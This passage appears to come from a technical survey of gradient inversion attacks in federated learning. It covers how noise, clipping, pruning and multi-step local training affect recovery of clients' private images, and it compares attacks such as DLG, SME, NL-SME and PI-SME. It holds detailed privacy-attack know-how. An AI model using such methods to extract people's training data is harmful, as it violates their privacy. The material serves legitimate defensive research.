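Most of the attacks described so far were given the exact gradient of the private images. A client may instead add noise to its gradient, or train for several steps and send only the total change in weights. The gradient computed from the true images then no longer exactly matches what the attacker receives, so even a perfect search for the best match usually returns slightly wrong images.

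### How gradient errors reach the image

In the earlier example, the image has two patterns, with singular values 10 and 1. One unit of the first pattern changes the gradient by 10, so a gradient error of size $e$ in that direction moves the recovered image by $e/10$. An error of the same size in the other direction moves it by $e$. Noise therefore causes a larger error in the second pattern, which is also the one that gradient descent recovers more slowly.

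More iterations do not repair this damage and can add to it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the dummy image starts with an error of 0.5 in the slow pattern, which is a squared error of 0.25. With a step size of 1/200, the squared error falls to an average of 0.20 after about 22 steps, then climbs towards 1 as the search fits the noise. The gradient distance falls throughout, so the attacker can't use it to decide when to stop.

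Noise also means that a large gradient mismatch no longer proves the search has failed. If a client adds noise of variance 0.01 to each of a ResNet-18's 11 million gradient entries, the noise vector has a length of about 330, so even the true image has a gradient distance of about 330 instead of zero. Most of this noise does not hinder the attack, however, because small changes to a 32 × 32 colour image can move the gradient in at most 3,072 directions, and the part of the noise in those directions has a length of only about 5.5.

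### The Inversion Influence Function

Zhang and colleagues generalise this calculation to predict the damage from any small gradient error $\delta$. To first order, a perfect attacker's image error is

$$\mathcal{I}(\delta) = \lVert (J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \delta \rVert ,$$

which they call the Inversion Influence Function. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 \sum_i 1/s_i^2$. In the two-pattern example this is $1.01\,\sigma^2$, and 99% of it comes from the slow pattern.

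One can compute the function without running an attack by finding the image change $b$ that minimises $\lVert \delta - Jb \rVert^2$. Each step of this smaller search takes two products with the Jacobian, but the search has the same condition number as the attack near the true image, so it can also be slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a lower bound that takes less computation, $\lVert J^\top\delta\rVert / \lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $J^\top J$. In the example, the bound is exact for noise in the fast direction but 100 times too small for noise in the slow direction.

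In tests with a ResNet-18 on MNIST digits, the lower bound was close to the measured error of a Euclidean attack. The errors on CIFAR-10 images were larger than the function predicted, which Zhang and colleagues take as a hint that a stronger attack may exist. If the first-order approximation holds, the excess error measures how far the search fell short. The agreement elsewhere is partly a result of tuning a stabilising constant to fit the measured errors.

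Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly on LeNet. For each image, they picked four noise directions with different eigenvalues $\lambda = s^2$ and added noise of the same size in each. On MNIST, the mean squared error was almost exactly proportional to $1/\lambda$, as the theory predicts. Noise in a direction with a large eigenvalue left some digits fully recognisable. On CIFAR-10, the errors followed the curve less closely, but $1/\lambda$ still worked as a lower bound.

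The same amount of random noise protects some people's data better than others'. On a trained network with noise of variance 0.001, privacy seemed reasonable judging by the average error, but the error varied widely between individual digits and between whole classes. Uniformly distributed starting weights exposed the images most, normally distributed ones less, and those set by the Kaiming and Xavier schemes, which scale the weights to the size of each layer, least. That comparison covered only ten images, with three attacks on each.

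### Noise, clipping and pruning

Zhu, Liu and Han tested gradient noise as a defence against DLG in 2019. Noise of variance 0.0001 did not stop the attack, and 0.001 left visible artefacts in the reconstructions. At 0.01 the attack failed, but the noise also reduced the model's accuracy. These thresholds depend on the size of the gradient, so noise that hides the small gradient of a trained network may barely affect the large gradient of an untrained one.

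Clipping limits the length of a gradient. If a client shortens a gradient of length 5 to length 1, every entry shrinks to a fifth but the direction stays the same, so an attack that uses the cosine distance is unaffected. Clipping is useful when combined with noise, because it shrinks the signal but not the noise. In the two-pattern example, shrinking the gradient to a fifth reduces the singular values to about 2 and 0.2, so a noise error of size $e$ moves the image by $e/2$ or $5e$, depending on the pattern. Some private training methods clip each image's gradient before averaging, which also changes how much each image contributes to the batch.

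Pruning sets the smallest entries to zero, which removes equations instead of making them less exact. In the 2019 tests, pruning up to 10% of the entries had little effect on DLG, and the images became unrecognisable at somewhat more than 20%. That threshold applies to DLG and doesn't measure how much information remains. A client that deletes 99% of a ResNet-18's entries still sends about 110,000 numbers, compared with 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR image. This doesn't prove that the image is recoverable, but later attacks did recover more from altered gradients. The Bayesian attack of Balunović and colleagues gained 2 to 4 dB by modelling exactly how clients deleted entries and added noise. *Learning to Invert* reports that a model trained on auxiliary data can break compression defences that had seemed very effective.

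### A diffusion attack on noisy gradients

Meng and colleagues use a diffusion model to supply what the noise hides. At each denoising step, the attack mixes the model's own random step with a step that reduces the gradient distance, giving the latter a weight of 0.2. The diffusion model had learned from face photographs. These are the results for 256 × 256 CelebA faces and a small convolutional network:

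| Variance of the Gaussian noise | Mean squared error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00008 | 41.1 dB |
| 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 28.0 dB |
| 0.001 | 0.0039 | 24.1 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.0366 | 15.0 dB |
| 0.1 | 0.1252 | 9.0 dB |

The squared error grows roughly tenfold as the noise variance rises from 0.001 to 0.01, as it would if noise alone caused the error. Below that range the error grows more slowly, and above it the limited range of pixel values caps the error. Laplacian noise of the same variance gave nearly the same scores.

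The results for noisy gradients are for the best intermediate image in each run. PSNR peaked and then fell as the image came closer to matching the noisy gradient. An attacker without the true image cannot tell when PSNR peaks, so a real attack would be less accurate than these results suggest.

At a noise variance of 0.01, DLG reached a PSNR of 6.6 dB, Geiping and colleagues' attack 11.3 dB, and GGL, which searches a generator's codes, 13.9 dB. The diffusion attack's mean squared error was only 7% lower than GGL's, a smaller lead than the PSNRs indicate. Noise with a variance of 0.01 prevented a close copy even with a strong image prior, as it had in 2019, although the two experiments used different networks and images.

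#### The error bounds

Meng and colleagues also prove two bounds on what they call the reconstruction error. At any denoising step, many clean images $x$ are compatible with the current noisy one. The attack computes the gradient of their average, $\hat{x}$, instead of the average of their gradients. The upper bound limits the difference between the two:

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[g(x)] - g(\hat{x}) \rVert \le \frac{n}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,\lVert J \rVert\;\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert ,$$

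where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. This difference is not an error in the pixels. If a one-pixel image has the gradient $x^2$ and the values 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average gradient is 0.5, the gradient of the average is 0.25, and the difference is 0.25. If the gradient were linear in the pixel, the difference would be zero however wrong the image was. The first factor also shrinks as the noise grows, so the bound does not explain by itself why noise protects the client.

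The lower bound concerns the same kind of difference, but in the attack's distance instead of the gradient. It assumes that this distance is smooth and strongly convex in the gradient, that the Jacobian has full rank, and that the compatible images follow a Gaussian distribution with variances $\tau_i^2$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\beta\lambda_{\min} - \alpha L\bigr)\sum_i \tau_i^2, \qquad L = \frac{n}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)} .$$

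Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $J^\top J$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the smoothness and convexity of the distance. $L$ rises with the noise until the variance reaches 1, and Meng and colleagues tested variances no higher than 0.1. They state instead that $L$ falls as the noise grows, which would raise the bound. The formula for $L$ is also questionable, because $L$ should describe how the network's gradient changes with the image, and noise that the client adds afterwards cannot affect that. A larger $\lambda_{\min}$ also raises the bound, even though it makes the image easier to recover from a noisy gradient. The evidence that noise limits this attack therefore comes from the experiments rather than the bounds.

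### Simulating the client's local steps

In FedAvg, a client that trains on $N$ images for $E$ epochs with batches of size $B$ takes $T = E\lceil N/B\rceil$ steps. The server knows the weights before and after, $w_0$ and $w_T$, but not those in between. With a learning rate $\eta$, it can calculate only the average gradient,

$$\frac{w_0 - w_T}{\eta T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} g_\tau ,$$

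in which each $g_\tau$ belongs to different weights and possibly to different images.

Suppose a model's output is its single weight, $w = 1$, times a single pixel, $x$. The correct output is 0 and the loss is half the squared output, so the gradient is $wx^2$. If the pixel is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first gradient is 0.64 and the weight falls to 0.68. The second gradient is 0.435 and the weight falls to 0.462. The average gradient is 0.538. An attacker who treats this as the gradient at the original weight solves $x^2 = 0.538$ and gets 0.73. The attacker can instead recover the correct pixel value, 0.8, by simulating both steps with different values until the final weight is 0.462.

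For a real network, the attacker has to differentiate through the simulation. The second gradient depends on the dummy images directly and also through the weights that the first step produced, so its derivative is

$$J(w_1) - \eta\, H(w_1)\, J(w_0),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Every further step adds another link to this chain, and the software has to keep the intermediate results in memory. The attacker also needs the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs, and does not know which images shared a batch or in what order the client used them.

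Guo and colleagues conclude that practical FedAvg by itself resists optimisation-based attacks, so they recommend several local steps and larger batches as a defence.

### Treating all steps as one batch

The simplest way to avoid simulation is to assume that the weights hardly move. *AGIC* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2022) combines all the client's mini-batches into one large batch and matches its gradient at the original weights, so the computation per iteration no longer grows with the number of local steps. For eight CIFAR-10 images, one per local step, 10,000 iterations took 6.7 minutes, compared with 33.2 minutes for simulation on the same GPU.

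This fivefold speed-up depends on small steps. The experiments used a learning rate of 0.0001, and Xu and colleagues advise against the approximation at 0.01. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.0001 would shift the recovered pixel by only about 0.00001.

With four local steps on an untrained ResNet, the approximation scored 14.3 dB on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 dB on CIFAR-100, while simulation scored 14.1 and 15.5 dB. The approximation saved time in this setting with about the same accuracy. Giving later layers more weight in the distance measure raised the scores to 16.2 and 19.1 dB. This weighting is not specific to FedAvg and also helped on single gradients.

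AGIC can also combine updates from different epochs. It makes a rough reconstruction from each update, pairs the images that look alike, and then searches for one image that fits both updates. For single-image gradients, combining two epochs gave a PSNR of 21.5 dB, compared with 20.4 and 19.1 dB for the epochs separately. This gain may come from the extra information in the second gradient rather than from a better search. The attack paired 98% of images correctly with one image per batch and 71% with four.

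### Surrogate models on a straight line

With larger or more numerous steps, the attacker can look for other weights at which a single gradient would explain the update. In the one-weight example, the pixel 0.8 produces the average gradient of 0.538 at a weight of 0.84, which lies between the old weight and the new one. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023), in *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)*, search along the straight line

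$$\hat{w} = \alpha w_0 + (1-\alpha) w_T$$

and optimise $\alpha$ together with the dummy images. The extra variable adds less than 1% to the computation.

They prove that a suitable point exists on the line if the weights move in a two-dimensional plane and the path meets certain conditions. In three dimensions, a spiral path can defeat the method. In their tests, the weights stayed close to a plane during real local training, with more than 90% of each gradient's length in two directions. On handwritten characters, the gradient of the true images at the best point on the line had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 1.00 with the update, averaged over 100 runs.

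The table compares SME with DLFA, a simulation attack, and with Geiping and colleagues' attack, which treats the update as one gradient. Each client has 50 CIFAR-100 images and an untrained network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Times are for 100 attacks on a V100 GPU.

| Local steps | Simulation | SME | Simulation PSNR | SME PSNR | One-gradient PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
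| 50 | 33.2 h, 11.1 GB | 1.6 h, 2.8 GB | 20.3 dB | 23.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 100 | 67.6 h, 29.9 GB | 1.6 h, 2.8 GB | 19.5 dB | 21.7 dB | 14.8 dB |
| 250 | not run, about 102 GB | 1.6 h, 2.8 GB | not run | 18.3 dB | 12.1 dB |

SME was 21 times faster than the simulation at 50 local steps here and 42 times faster at 100, even though it ran 2.5 times as many iterations. On handwritten characters it was up to 103 times faster. Each iteration of the simulation therefore took about 50 times as long as one of SME's at 50 steps and about 105 times as long at 100, so the simulation's time per iteration grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of local steps.

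SME was faster than simulation but did not always reconstruct better images. On handwritten characters, simulation scored 0.2 to 0.7 dB higher in three of six settings. The results also do not refute Guo and colleagues' conclusion about FedAvg, because SME's main tests used very small networks.

Simulation usually matched the update more closely than SME did, even where its images were worse. At 100 steps on CIFAR-100, its cosine distance was 0.018, compared with 0.047 for SME. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko suggest that different data can take a model from the same starting weights to the same final weights. But a distance of 0.018 is not an exact match, so an unfinished search or a wrong guess about the mini-batches could also explain the result.

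### Curved paths and averaged gradients

If the cosine distance between the update and the surrogate gradient of the true images is 0.02, rescaling both to length 1 leaves a difference of length 0.2. This difference acts like noise and distorts the slow patterns most. It can be reduced by improving the surrogate but not by searching for longer.

The first version of NL-SME, by Xia, Yu and colleagues, in *Non-Linear Trajectory Modeling for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, replaces the line with a quadratic Bézier curve,

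$$w(t) = (1-t)^2 w_0 + 2t(1-t)P + t^2 w_T .$$

The control point $P$ bends the curve and has as many coordinates as the network has weights. The attack also multiplies each entry of the surrogate gradient by its own adjustable factor between 0.1 and 10. An ablation on CIFAR-100 separates the two changes:

| Version | Cosine distance | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| SME | 0.056 | 21.4 dB |
| with the curve only | 0.104 | 19.1 dB |
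| with the factors only | 0.026 | 22.5 dB |
| with both | 0.003 | 26.2 dB |

The curve alone made the attack worse, so the results do not support curvature as the main reason for the gain on this dataset. On handwritten characters pooled from five clients, however, the curve alone raised PSNR from 20.7 to 24.9 dB.

The claimed "94%–98% performance gaps" over SME refer to the matching loss. In one test on single-client data, the loss fell by 97%, from 0.0326 to 0.0009, but PSNR rose only from 21.5 to 22.4 dB. The adjustable factors can reduce the loss without improving the images, because they can rescale individual gradient entries to fit the update.

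Xia and colleagues' revised method drops the curve. It lets the surrogate leave the straight line, penalises the distance it moves, and averages the gradients at two points on either side of it. They show that if the gradient changes nonlinearly with the weights, the average gradient along a path need not equal the gradient at the average weights. For example, if the gradient is $w^3$ and the weights are 0 and 2, the average gradient is 4 but the gradient at the average weight is 1. Different mini-batches are another source of mismatch. A single-point match can therefore be imperfect even with the true images.

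Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, average the gradients at seven fixed points on a Bézier curve, using Gauss–Legendre weights, a standard rule for approximating an integral from a few points. Their attack is called PI-SME. They compared it with the curved version of NL-SME, again on small convolutional networks:

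| Images and local steps | SME | NL-SME | PI-SME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 steps | 21.9 dB | 25.8 dB | 26.5 dB |
| CIFAR-100, 250 steps | 18.3 dB | 20.3 dB | 23.2 dB |
| Handwritten characters, 100 steps | 22.3 dB | 24.1 dB | 25.3 dB |
| Handwritten characters, 250 steps | 21.4 dB | 23.1 dB | 24.4 dB |

Each PI-SME iteration needs seven gradient evaluations instead of one, so NL-SME needs seven times as many iterations for a fair comparison. The extra iterations did not close the gap. On CIFAR-100 with 100 steps, NL-SME stayed at 25.8 dB, and with 250 steps it fell from 20.2 to 19.3 dB. During the longer runs at 250 steps, the loss with the adjustable factors kept falling, but the loss without them rose from 0.0147 to 0.0233, because the extra iterations were fitting the factors rather than the images.

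Three points worked almost as well as seven (23.0 dB versus 23.2 dB at 250 steps), so PI-SME could probably run with less than half the computation.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya also tested the surrogates with the true images and the client's hidden weights. At 250 steps, the best single point on the real path had a cosine distance of 0.045 from the average gradient, while two points on a fitted curve reached 0.014. This supports averaging, but the comparison is biased towards the curve because they adjusted its control point to minimise the same distance.

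### Adaptive optimisers

These methods assume that the client trains with plain gradient steps. Many clients instead use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each gradient entry by its recent size. In Adam's first step, every weight with a clearly non-zero gradient changes by almost the same amount, and only the sign of the change depends on the gradient. A gradient of (3, −0.01, 0.5) produces an update proportional to about (1, −1, 1). The cosine distance between these two vectors is 0.33, so an attacker who treats the update as a gradient sees a large mismatch even with the true image.

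Hatamizadeh and colleagues had already attacked updates from a whole epoch of training with momentum, using the BatchNorm statistics that the client updates during training. *Gradient Inversion Attacks Beyond SGD* (2026) covers Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad. It derives a rule for reading labels from their updates and optimises the dummy images to reproduce the observed update instead of a gradient. It reports better results than gradient matching on ImageNet and on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The new objective also strengthened attacks on ordinary gradient steps, where the server already has the gradient, so part of the benefit there must come from a better search for the images.
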